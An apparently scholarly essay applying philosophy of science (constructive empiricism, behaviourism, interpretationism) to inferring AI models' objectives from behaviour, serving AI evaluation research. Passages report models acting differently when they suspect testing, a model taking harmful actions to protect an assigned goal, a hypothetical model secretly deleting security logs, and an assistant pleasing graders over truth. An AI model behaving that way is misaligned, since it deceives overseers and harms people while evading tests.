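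In the earlier example of places A and B, there are four unknown rewards, one for staying in each place and one for leaving it. The agent's policy under one discount factor gives only two numbers, the probabilities of leaving A and of leaving B. Its policy under a second discount factor gives two more. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference, so these four numbers have to determine only three unknowns, and they do. The extra number provides a check. If no set of rewards fits all four, either the agent's rewards changed between observations or it doesn't choose in the way the theory assumes.

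This result is hard to apply. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in measuring the policies can become large errors in the inferred reward. If the same action can lead to different outcomes in each, the result requires a reward that depends only on the state and the action. An agent that cares where each step ends gets a different average reward for trying to go right on a slippery grid than on a dry one, so there is no single *f* to recover. Changing the discount factor avoids that problem, but an experimenter can't directly set an agent's patience. She could imitate impatience by making each step more likely to be the last, but this works only if the agent believes she has done so.

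Both results avoid Duhem and Quine's problem by assuming that the agent knows how each new environment works and that the observer knows how the agent's goals and beliefs lead to its actions. With a language model, the observer knows neither what the model believes about the environment nor how its goals and beliefs lead to its actions.

### A known goal and an unknown model of the world

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, instead study an observer who knows the agent's goal but not its beliefs. She can see the quantity *Y* that the agent maximizes, and she wants to predict what the agent will do after its environment changes. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the best action according to that model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects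 of each decision in the original environment are correct. The observer knows those effects too.

In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Before the change, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 0 works for half of these patients and treatment 1 for all of them. Among the other patients, each treatment works for a third. The hospital then wants to use the system for people who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Here are the recovery rates according to two causal models, either of which the system might have learned:

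| Patients | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, according to the second model | 80% | 40% |

The models match on everything anyone has observed, including how recovery varies with blood pressure, and differ only in what they predict would happen to patients with poor blood pressure if a drug corrected it. Under the first model, treatment 1 would then work for two-thirds of these patients and treatment 0 for none. Under the second, treatment 0 would work for all of them and treatment 1 for none. The models can differ here because good blood pressure may just be a sign of general fitness, and a drug can produce the sign without the fitness. A system with the first model would give these patients treatment 1 and a system with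 the second would give them treatment 0, even though both systems have the same goal and have always behaved alike.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Suppose the change sets some variable to a value *z*, which occurred with probability P(*z*) in the original environment, and suppose *Y* runs from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, where the decision doesn't affect that variable and the agent has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out decision *d′* if and only if some other decision *d* satisfies:

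> P(*z*) × average *Y* given *d* and *z* > P(*z*) × average *Y* given *d′* and *z* + 1 − P(*z*)

The left side is the worst that *d* could do, because it assumes that *d* fails in every case where it wasn't observed with *z*. The right side is the best that *d′* could do, because it assumes that *d′* succeeds in every case where *d′* wasn't observed with *z*. If the worst result for *d* beats the best for *d′*, then *d* does better than *d′* in every model that fits the data. If no alternative passes this test against *d′*, then *d′* could still be the best choice in some model that fits the data. In the medical example, the worst result for treatment 1 is 0.4 and the best for treatment 0 is 0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. The worst result for treatment 0 is 0.2 and the best for treatment 1 is 1, so she can't rule out treatment 1 either.

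The condition is hard to meet. The left side is never more than P(*z*) and the right side is never less than 1 − P(*z*), so in this simplest case the observer can rule something out only if *z* already occurred more than half the time. With the recovery rates in the example, more than two-thirds of the original patients would have to have had good blood pressure for the observer to rule anything out. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behavior in the original environment rules out nothing if the agent learns that something about the variable has changed but not how.

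These are worst-case results that allow any causal model that fits the data. An observer can make better predictions if she has good reasons to think some models unlikely, or if she has watched the agent in several environments. But the results also assume that she knows the agent's goal. If the agent maximizes something other than *Y*, and she can't say how closely the two are related, she again can't rule out any decision. Suppose we say that an agent intends to be fair if it believes that its decisions would have turned out equally well, on average, had the people affected belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of data on the agent's behavior can refute that intention or come close to confirming it.

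### Is test behavior a fair sample?

Even a well-chosen set of situations can mislead if the way the tester presents them affects the result. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct conflicts in which it could protect an assigned goal only by causing some harm. They then presented 94 of these conflicts in several ways, keeping the goal and the harm the same:

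| Presentation | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Short story, model picks one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Short story, model describes its next action | 47.8% |
| Short story, model acts by calling a software tool | 73.8% |
| Simulated mailbox, facts and harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| Simulated mailbox, model must infer which action protects the goal | 25.4% |
| Simulated mailbox, model must also find the facts | 2.8% |

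A tester asking whether the model puts its goal above avoiding harm would get a different answer from each row. Among responses that clearly chose one or the other, 52% were harmful when the model described its action and 85% when it called a tool. In the last row, the model never reached a decision either way in 84% of runs, and about one in six of the rest ended in harm. The 2.8% in that row therefore reflects the model's competence more than its priorities, which is Duhem's problem again. A language model sorted the runs into these categories, and a researcher who checked 30 of the mailbox runs by hand agreed with it on 25.

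The model's priorities still followed a pattern. Adding a story to the bare description of each conflict moved the model toward refusal by a roughly constant amount, and the conflicts most likely to end in harm mostly remained so (rank correlation 0.69). So a tester might learn which conflicts are riskiest for this model without learning how often it would cause harm in any of them. Jaipersaud and Creager studied only one model, and others might be more consistent.

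Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that does believe it might still act as it would anywhere else. But Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could use this awareness to appear harmless in tests but behave differently when deployed.

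There is some evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described a task that tempts models to take an illegitimate shortcut. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior cut the rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line may also have hinted at what the tester wanted.

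*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic obtained using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, the readings suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

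The theorem of Bellot and colleagues suggests how serious the problem could be if we treat "nobody is testing me" as the new condition *z*. In the simplest case, an observer can rule out a decision only if *z* held in more than half of the cases she has seen. If a model suspects a test 96% of the time, it may have assumed *z* in as few as 4% of cases. The comparison is loose, because a model can suspect a test and still think it unlikely, and because the theorem allows for the worst case. Still, running thousands more tests wouldn't help if the model suspected those too.

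A tester could instead try to change what the model believes about being tested, as Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders. Convincing a suspicious model that it isn't in a test is much harder than telling a model that it is in one, which peralice did with one sentence.

Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests like the one in July 2026, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about why. The explanations are better training and the newer models detecting more often that they are being tested. The improvement should carry over to real use if it comes from training, but it may not if it comes from detecting tests. Another good result in a test that the model detects would fit both explanations.

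## Can one rely on a goal description without believing it?

Developers often have to decide how to use a model before anyone knows which explanation of its behavior is right, so they may want to rely on a goal description without claiming that it is true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended a similar attitude toward scientific theories, *constructive empiricism*, in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He holds that science aims only at theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning right about everything observable, past, present and future. Scientific realists hold that science aims at a literally true account of the world, so that accepting a theory means believing it. On van Fraassen's view, a physicist who accepts a theory of electrons needs to believe only that it is empirically adequate, though he doesn't call it irrational for her to believe in electrons too.

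Van Fraassen reads theories literally, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains. In a theory of electrons, the claim that electrons exist is true or false, and isn't shorthand for what happens in laboratories. He did not write about goal descriptions, but his view extends to them fairly easily. Read literally, "prefers truthful answers" means that a model has a preference. A researcher can use the description and stay agnostic about the preference, but she can't avoid the question of whether it exists by saying that "prefers" only means "usually gives".

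*Acceptance* also commits the physicist to using the theory's concepts to deal with new phenomena, betting that she can account for them without giving it up. At work she may talk exactly as a believer would. Several philosophers have objected that someone who relies on a theory this heavily simply believes it. In *Reconstructed Empiricism*, Dellsén answers with a definition from L. Jonathan Cohen. Believing a claim means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means having a policy of treating it as given in some context. A defense lawyer can accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his case, even if she feels sure that he did it.

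This definition preserves the distinction but is a problem for van Fraassen, because it allows someone to accept a theory without even believing it is empirically adequate. Dellsén imagines a biologist who uses Darwin's theory every day at work, though her religion prevents her from believing any part of it. Similarly, a security team might design safeguards on the assumption that a language model is trying to escape, even though everyone on the team doubts it, because wrongly assuming the opposite would do far more harm.

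Scientists also value theories that are simple, wide in scope or good at explaining things. Van Fraassen counts these virtues as reasons to use a theory, not reasons to believe it. Newton's theory of gravity explains the tides and Bohr's theory of the atom explained hydrogen, yet physicists no longer think either is true. The encyclopedia also describes a 2007 experiment by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who asked people whether one disease or a combination of two had caused a patient's symptoms. Most people chose the combination only when told it was ten times as likely as the single disease. A researcher may likewise prefer one short goal description to a list of 30 principles because it is easier to remember and apply, but its brevity is poor evidence that the model has that goal.

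Van Fraassen's standard of empirical adequacy is stricter than Friedman's, which covers only the phenomena that interest economists. Hausman (1998), in *Problems with Realism in Economics*, argues that the standards differ because Friedman asked what science is for, while van Fraassen asked what people can know about things they can't observe.

### Three rungs

A researcher could make three claims for a goal description, each stronger than the one before. The examples come from the question-answering assistant.

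| Claim | What the description has to get right | Example that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| It fits the test set | The outputs that testers have recorded | "Tell the truth", on the 990 questions without grader errors |
| It is empirically adequate | Everything observable that the agent ever does | "Say what graders accept", if the assistant looks up its answers in a complete table |
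| It is true | What produces the behavior as well | "Say what graders accept", if the assistant works out what its graders want |

Van Fraassen makes the middle claim precise by treating a theory as a family of models, each of which describes a way the world could be. The theory is empirically adequate if the observable parts of at least one model match everything observable that actually happens. His main example is Newton's belief that the center of the solar system is at absolute rest. Suppose someone keeps Newton's laws but claims that the whole system is drifting at a steady 100 kilometers per second. People can observe only how bodies move relative to one another, so if either theory is empirically adequate, the other is too. An astronomer can therefore accept Newton's mechanics without having an opinion on the drift.

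Even a perfect reproduction score shows only that a description fits the behavior observed so far, so a researcher who accepts the description because of its score goes beyond her data. The philosopher Gideon Rosen pointed out that the evidence so far never favors "this theory fits everything observable" over "this theory fits everything observed so far". The encyclopedia therefore advises constructive empiricists not to argue from underdetermination, because that argument would count against acceptance as well as belief. Van Fraassen admits that acceptance is risky, but replies that taking this risk is no reason to take the larger risk of believing the theory.

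A score of 95% raises a further problem, because the description is wrong about one output in twenty and so can't be empirically adequate. Scientists are often in this position, since many of their best theories don't fit some observations. One reply is that acceptance comes in degrees, so a scientist can mostly accept a theory that she thinks gets most observable things right. The researcher can mostly accept her description in the same way.

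Van Fraassen's view specifies what the researcher commits herself to by accepting a description, but it gives her little help in deciding whether a test of 1,000 questions is large enough to justify accepting it. *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), a critical chapter on van Fraassen, argues that he gives no guide to which theories deserve acceptance, and attributes this to a deep skepticism about learning from experience by induction. Van Fraassen has written that he doesn't think there is any such thing as induction.

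A weaker standard would reduce the risk. Hricko, in *How to understand empirical adequacy as an aim of science*, argues that a theory needs to fit only what somebody observes at some time, and treats this as one aim of science among several. This standard seems too lax for auditing an AI system. Suppose a model deletes security logs at night and nobody ever finds out. The description "never tampers with logs" would fit everything anyone observes. But it would fail van Fraassen's standard, because the deletion happened and a person looking at the right screen would have seen it.

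*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) applies constructive empiricism to AI. It proposes that developers keep a simple, readable stand-in for a model and revise it whenever the two disagree. In the paper's trial, the model was a small neural network that sorts abalone (a kind of sea snail) into three classes using seven measurements of each animal. A separate tool estimates which measurements mattered most to each answer. Starting with the top three, the algorithm that builds the stand-in draws a "box", a range of values within which every recorded case got the same answer. If a new case falls outside the boxes, the algorithm stretches one to include it or, if that would conflict with earlier cases, makes a new box containing only the new case.

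This procedure keeps the stand-in in perfect agreement with the recorded answers. Müller and colleagues call this empirical adequacy, but they require no guarantee about answers that nobody has recorded, so it is only the first of the three claims. The agreement is also easy to achieve, because a box with one case in it just records that case, much as a constitution of unlimited length could list every choice in the data. The number of revisions that new cases force would be better evidence, and Müller and colleagues suggest documenting such figures.

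### If it isn't true, why does it work?

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave what became the best-known argument for realism. He argued that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Van Fraassen answered with an analogy to Darwin. Theories compete, and scientists discard those that fail to capture real regularities in what people observe, so the success of the survivors is unsurprising whether or not they are true. Friedman's argument about the survival of firms has the same form.

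Realists usually reply that this explains why the theories still in use have good records, but not why any particular theory works. Similarly, a chess club's policy of admitting only strong players explains why the club is full of strong players, but not what makes any of them good at chess.

Neither Putnam nor van Fraassen applied the argument to goal descriptions, but each side has a point there. An algorithm that tries many descriptions and keeps the best is a form of selection, so a high score on the data it used to choose needs no further explanation. A high score on fresh data does need one, but the explanation need not be that the description is true. "Tell the truth" would predict most of the grader-pleasing assistant's answers to new questions of the same kind, because its graders are usually right. Putnam's argument gives the researcher reason to think that something connects her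 description to the behavior, and in this case the connection is the graders' accuracy.

The argument also leaves out how many of the candidate descriptions were false, as later critics pointed out about scientific theories. Suppose a search produces 1,000 descriptions. One is true and certain to pass a test on fresh data, and each of the others has a 2% chance of passing. About 20 false descriptions will pass along with the true one. A description that passes therefore has only about a 1 in 21 chance of being true, even though each false description was very unlikely to pass.

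### The best of a bad lot

Realists often rely on *inference to the best explanation*, the rule that we should believe whichever available hypothesis best explains the evidence. A doctor follows this rule when she infers measles from a rash and a fever. Van Fraassen replies that scientists' behavior fits another account equally well, in which they believe only that their best theories are empirically adequate. He also objects that the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. A detective who carefully picks the most likely of three suspects will still be wrong if the burglar was someone else.

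This objection applies to the methods that recover goal descriptions, because they choose among candidates proposed by a language model. But it also counts against van Fraassen's own position. If nobody had thought of "say what graders accept", the best candidate for the assistant might have been "tell the truth", which is neither true of the assistant nor empirically adequate. A bad lot of candidates is therefore a reason to doubt the best one's predictions as well as its truth. Staying agnostic about the assistant's motive would not have protected a developer who relied on the assistant to find security flaws.

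The philosopher Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), argues from history that the possibility van Fraassen raises is often realized. Scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of when a theory conceived only later would have fitted their evidence as well. Darwin thought that the parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. If able scientists have so often missed good alternatives, today's scientists are probably missing some too. Realists can answer that modern science has far more people looking for alternatives and better ways of testing them.

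The goals of AI systems have no comparable history, so Stanford's induction has little evidence to draw on there. But the worry has other support, since training may produce goals that no person would have or think of. One could test the search by giving it behavior with a strange source. Findeis and colleagues did something like this with their rules about cats, the color green, and lemon ice cream, and their algorithm largely recovered them. That is encouraging for arbitrary preferences that people can state in a few words, but it gives little evidence about goals for which people have no words.

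### Can anyone observe an objective?

Van Fraassen counts something as observable only if people could perceive it without instruments in the right circumstances. The moons of Jupiter qualify because an astronaut could go and look at them, but electrons don't. By this standard, Hausman says, beliefs and preferences are unobservable, since nobody has seen or smelled one. But physicists introduced electrons as something new, he adds, whereas people have explained each other by beliefs and preferences for thousands of years. Someone agnostic about all preferences must also doubt that her son prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Hausman concludes that the dispute between realists and van Fraassen hardly matters to economics.

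His argument is about people, and it is weaker for language models. The idea of a preference is just as familiar in both cases, but people haven't had time to form a settled common-sense view of what chatbots prefer. A researcher can be certain which ice cream her son likes and agnostic about whether a model prefers truth, without being a skeptic in general.

*Constructive Empiricism Now* (van Fraassen, 2001) gives a reason to doubt that recording what happens inside a model would count as observing its objective. Van Fraassen lists brain scanners among the instruments that people wrongly treat as windows onto a hidden world. He suggests thinking of these instruments as producing new observable phenomena, which theories then have to fit. He compares the image in a microscope to a rainbow, which he calls a "public hallucination". Everyone can see a rainbow and cameras can photograph it, but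 there is no colored arch in the sky. People can check a tree's reflection in a pond by looking at the tree, but they have no such way to check a microscope's image of a single-celled animal.

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that this mistook how people use microscopes. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of a 1983 book, he argues that people learn to see through a microscope by doing things with it. A biologist who injects fluid into part of a cell watches the needle go in, and becomes more confident that the part is there. Elsewhere Hacking describes a machine that makes metal grids of the same shape in smaller and smaller sizes. The smallest are invisible to the naked eye, but microscopes that work on quite different physical principles all show the expected shape. Hacking finds it absurd to call this a coincidence. Van Fraassen replies that "we made the grid that way" assumes the very thing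 in dispute, and that agreement between instruments need not have a true explanation. That is a lot to accept in order to stay agnostic about a grid. *Experience generalized* offers another reason to resist agnosticism. It argues that the senses owe their authority to an unbroken physical connection with the object, and that instruments can supply one too.

The line between observable and unobservable falls in an odd place for language models, which neither van Fraassen nor Hacking was discussing. A printout of a model's internal activity can be read on a screen just as its answers can, so if the answers are phenomena that a theory has to fit, the printouts are too. The assistant that looks up its answers and the assistant that works them out would give the same answers but produce different printouts. So even a strict constructive empiricist could have observable evidence against "it works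 out what graders want", provided somebody has said what the printout should look like if that description is right.

She would still not have observed the wanting. Müller and colleagues similarly say that adding measurements of a model to the record of its answers reduces the number of stand-ins that fit, but doesn't reveal the model's "real reasoning". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) takes this attitude to the features that researchers extract from a model's internal activity. Researchers can use these features for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts.

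AI researchers also have something like Hacking's grid. They can train a model toward a goal they choose, a *planted objective*, and check whether their methods find it. Van Fraassen's reply to Hacking is more convincing here than it was for the grid, because training toward a goal can easily produce something else. In the vault problem, trying to train a direct translator could produce a human simulator instead.

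### What it would do if nobody were watching

An auditor wants to know what a model would do if it were unwatched. If the model will be unwatched at some point, an empirically adequate description has to fit its behavior then. But auditors also ask about situations that may never arise. For example, a company might ask whether a model would cause blackouts if it controlled a power grid. If the answer is worrying, the company won't give the model control of the grid, and there will be no such behavior for the description to fit.

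This looks like a question for which van Fraassen has no room, because he denies that statements about what would have happened are objectively true or false. The philosopher James Ladyman argued in *What's Really Wrong with Constructive Empiricism?* (2000) that the denial undermines the whole view. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To call something observable is to say that we would observe it if it were present in the right conditions.
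2. Constructive empiricism needs objective facts about what is observable, since otherwise there are none about which theories are empirically adequate.
3. So it needs objective facts about what would happen in situations that never arise.

Monton and van Fraassen (2003), in *Constructive Empiricism and Modal Nominalism*, reply that such statements are true or false only relative to what the speaker holds fixed. "If you had looked in the drawer, you would have seen the letter" is true because the letter is in the drawer and people's eyes work in the usual way. It is less clear whether a bomb would have exploded if someone had pulled the pin. It would have if we hold fixed that the bomb was armed, but the person holding it may say no, because she would never have pulled the pin without disarming it first.

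On their account, what is observable depends only on ordinary facts about things and human senses. They mention a researcher for the Canadian military who studied which gun flashes are visible at night from within rifle range. He had to measure things like the brightness and duration of flashes, and didn't need to investigate other possible worlds. Ladyman answered in 2004 that extending such results to things nobody ever observes requires real laws of nature, not just regularities in what has happened so far. Van Fraassen doesn't believe in such laws, so this part of the dispute remains open.

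Monton and van Fraassen do not discuss audits, but their reply shows an auditor that she must say what she is holding fixed. An executive might assure her that the model wouldn't misbehave unwatched, because the company would never leave it unwatched until it had passed every test. This is the same kind of answer as the one about disarming the bomb. The auditor wants to hold the present model fixed. If she also fixes the exact input and any random numbers the program uses, the output follows by arithmetic, much as seeing the letter follows from what is in the drawer. Her question then has a definite answer that even van Fraassen could accept.

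But that answer comes from the program, not the goal description. If she can't run the program in the situation she is worried about, because nobody can simulate months of control over a power grid, she has to rely on the description, and its empirical adequacy doesn't help. For the question-answering assistant, "tell the truth" and "say what graders accept" are both empirically adequate if it never meets a question on which its graders are wrong, but at least one is inadequate if its developers give it programs with flaws that the graders miss. Whether "tell the truth" is adequate therefore depends partly on whether the developers give it such programs, so they can't use its adequacy to decide whether to do so. They could make the hypothetical case actual by planting some flaws that the graders will miss and seeing what the assistant says. Where no such trial is possible, they need a reason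 to think that one of the descriptions is true.

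## Is there a fact about the objective beyond the behavior?

Some economists and philosophers hold that having a preference is nothing more than choosing in a certain pattern. If they are right, someone who knew what the question-answering assistant would do in every possible situation would know everything there is to know about its objective.

### Preference as a pattern of choice

In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody knew how to measure, by starting from what people buy. Suppose a shopper buys a basket of apples when she could have afforded a basket of pears. To be consistent, she must never buy the pears when she could have afforded the apples. Later economists proved that a shopper who obeys a stronger version of this rule buys exactly what she would if she were maximizing some utility function. In this tradition, known as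 revealed preference theory, a utility function summarizes consistent choices and helps predict new ones.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an extreme version of behaviourism in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). As Dietrich and List (2016) describe it in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, they hold that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory, and that a theory's content consists only of what it implies about choices. The claim about content matters more here because it implies that any two theories that agree about every choice are the same theory. On this view, an assistant that works out what its graders would accept and one that looks up the same answers in a complete table have the same preference, and it makes no sense to ask which of them really wanted approval.

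According to this view, behaviorism about preference, a model's objective is a pattern in its whole policy, which includes what it would do in situations it never meets. A researcher's description can therefore reproduce 95% of the model's recorded choices and may still be wrong about its objective. If the model would approve a program with a hidden flaw, "prefers truthful answers" is false of it, even if nobody ever shows it such a program.

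Critics have two standard objections to the view that a preference is only a pattern of choices. One is that choices don't reveal preferences unless the observer also knows the agent's beliefs. A man who stirs salt into his coffee because he thinks it is sugar doesn't prefer salty coffee. The other is that people use preferences to explain choices. If a preference for tea is only a pattern of choosing tea, "she chose tea because she prefers it" means "she chose tea because she chooses tea", which doesn't explain her choice.

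### Preference as a cause

Dietrich and List defend *mentalism*, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states that cause choices. They begin by separating a theory's evidence from its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. An economist could likewise accept choices as her only evidence and still have a theory about what lies behind them. Their main argument runs as follows:

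1. The best economic theories of decision-making can't be true unless something plays the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In a normal science, people should provisionally treat whatever the best theories require as real, as physicists do with electrons, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So people should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real.

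Van Fraassen would reject the second step, since he thinks a physicist can accept a theory of electrons without believing that electrons exist. Even a reader who accepts that step can't apply the argument directly to a language model. The argument applies only if the best theory of the model's behavior includes preferences, and a high score for one goal description doesn't establish that. The argument also wouldn't show which preferences the model has.

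Dietrich and List use the example of a dinner guest imagined by the economist Amartya Sen. The guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when offered only the medium and the small. No ranking of the apples fits both choices. He may be following a rule against taking the biggest, or he may want his host to think well of him. Dietrich and List hold that one explanation can be correct even if both fit all his choices, because the two explanations attribute different mental processes to him and would lead us to expect different answers if he honestly explained his choices.

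They add that the explanations may predict different choices in other situations, but a behaviorist can accept that. If the guest takes the large apple once his host has left the room, the pattern must include that choice as well. The two camps disagree only about agents that would behave alike in every situation.

In 2020 the philosopher Christopher Clarke argued that functionalism, a popular form of mentalism, doesn't really differ from behaviorism. Functionalists hold that a state is a preference because of how it combines with beliefs to produce action, whatever it is made of. According to Clarke, this view amounts to claims about dispositions, meaning what the agent would do in various circumstances. Similarly, something in a fragile glass makes it break when struck, but saying so adds hardly anything to the claim that it would break.

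Defenders of revealed preference also argue that it keeps economists out of psychologists' disputes and lets their theories apply to any agent, whatever goes on inside it. Critics reply that functionalism has the same benefits, since it doesn't specify what preferences are made of either. This is fair, but it makes Clarke's objection harder to answer, because the less a functionalist claims about what happens inside an agent, the less her view differs from a view about dispositions.

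She can still insist that a preference is a single state with many effects. If the guest stops caring what his host thinks, his choices of apples, wine and conversation should all change together. A list of his dispositions would record each change without explaining why they coincide.

### Goals as the best interpretation

A third view, *interpretationism*, holds that to have a goal is to be best interpreted as having it, given all one's dispositions to behave. Its best-known defenders are Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett. Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that on this view an agent's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. An interpreter has to assign both at once, so the view can explain the man with the salt. He wants sweet coffee and believes that the salt is sugar,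 which fits both his stirring and his grimace.

The interpreter also follows rules. Under Davidson's principle of charity, she should prefer interpretations on which the agent is mostly rational. Lewis thought decision theory, which describes how a rational agent acts on its beliefs and desires, systematized "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons." Dennett put more weight on prediction. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, explain his idea of a "real pattern" with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A small shape called a glider moves across the grid. The rules don't mention gliders, but anyone who tracks them can predict the grid with far less work than by calculating every cell. Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are real in this sense when attributing them makes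 behavior much easier to predict.

Interpretationism changes the significance of some of the formal results. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior can't rule out an agent that hates being in a place and always acts against its own interests. A mentalist thinks this could be the hidden truth about an agent that seems to like the place, but an interpretationist thinks an agent's goals are just those that the best interpretation of its behavior attributes to it, and an interpretation that makes the agent so perverse is a bad one. For an interpretationist, then, being roughly rational is part of what it means to have a goal.

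Interpretationists also accept that some questions about goals and beliefs have no answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a man who arrives at work and says he left his keycard at home. He might believe he left it in the bedroom, on a flat surface, or in a coat pocket. Many such beliefs would predict the same behavior, and there may be no fact about which one he has. Dietrich and List call this indeterminacy and distinguish it from underdetermination, where there is a fact but the evidence doesn't settle it.

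The three views have different consequences for a goal description:

| View | What makes the description true | Could it fit every disposition and still be false? | Could it fit a finite test and still be false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviorism | The agent would choose in that pattern | No | Yes |
| Interpretationism | It is part of the best interpretation of everything the agent would do | No, if no other interpretation is better | Yes |
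| Mentalism | A state that plays the role of that goal causes the choices | Yes | Yes |

If Clarke is right, functionalists belong with the behaviorists in this table. For an interpretationist, a description that fit every disposition, and fit them better than its rivals, could not be a mere predictive surrogate. But "tell the truth" could still be a surrogate despite its perfect score on the cleaned-up test. Even empirical adequacy in van Fraassen's sense would not rule this out, since dispositions include what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

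The last column is the same for all three views, so none of them lets a researcher infer an objective from a score of 95%. Their disagreement matters only after she has ruled out every rival objective that would produce different behavior in some situation.

### Block's machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses using a table, which lists a sensible reply to anything a person might type at any point in a conversation, up to a certain length. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the reply listed there. Nobody could build it, because even if a person could type only 1,000 different messages at each of 20 turns, the table would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. But the idea is coherent, and Block concluded that a machine could converse as well as a person and have the intelligence of a toaster.

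The assistant with the complete table of accepted answers is a small version of this machine. A behaviorist has to say that it prefers the answers its graders accept. An interpretationist apparently has to agree, and Dennett's test supports this attribution because "say what graders accept" is a much shorter description than the table.

She could reply that intuitions about impossible machines are weak evidence, since every machine people have met that converses this well did something cleverer than look up replies. She could also say that the goal belongs to whoever filled in the table, who must have worked out what graders accept. Or she could require that the behavior be produced in a certain way. That last reply works, but it gives up the idea that dispositions to behave are enough to determine the goal.

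A mentalist can more easily distinguish the table from the assistant that works out its answers, because nothing in the table functions as a preference. If the graders change their minds about a rule of grammar, one changed belief in the assistant will alter thousands of replies. Someone would have to change thousands of the table's entries one at a time, because no entry affects another. This difference is also the mentalist's best answer to Clarke, because it shows that two agents with the same dispositions to choose can differ in what connects those dispositions. Clarke could count the effects of changing an agent's internal workings as dispositions too, but they aren't patterns of choice, which are all that revealed preference theory allows.

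Language models are not tables of this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers left out every game that began with a particular one. The model played those games just as well as the others, which it could not have done by looking up games it had seen.

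An accurate description of a model need not correspond to a state inside it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* mentions a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, moves in which one piece uncovers an attack by another. An opponent could use this habit to predict the program's moves, even though the program may have no component for discovered attacks and may find each one separately by searching through possible moves. "Prefers truthful answers" could likewise be a good description of a model's behavior without corresponding to anything inside the model.

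### Do language models have goals to find?

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether chatbots meet the conditions that interpretationists and mentalists set. They find strong evidence that language models represent the world but leave open whether they have desires. The best evidence that they do comes from coding agents, which break a large task into smaller ones, test their work and change their plans when something fails. An interpretationist would naturally describe such an agent as wanting to satisfy the user's request.

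There are also reasons to doubt that an AI agent has an objective beyond its behavior. Its goals come from the user's instructions, and an agent without persistent memory keeps nothing from earlier sessions. Neither reason seems decisive, since an accountant can have goals even though her employer assigns her tasks, and a person with amnesia can still want things. A third reason is that training may produce a collection of habits with no clear order of priority.

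Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious problem is instability. Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's behavior a good deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two possible answers. Each session might produce a separate agent, one whose goal is to win at chess and another whose goal is to write a good poem. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it.

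Both answers could be right, but both make it easier to attribute goals to almost anything. If every change in behavior can count as a change of agent, no inconsistency counts against the attribution. If the model may be lying, its inconsistent statements don't count against the attribution either. Each answer therefore needs its own prediction. An agent that wants to win at chess should keep trying when the user rephrases the request or offers an easy excuse to stop, and a model that wants to please should change its answers when it learns what the user would like to hear.

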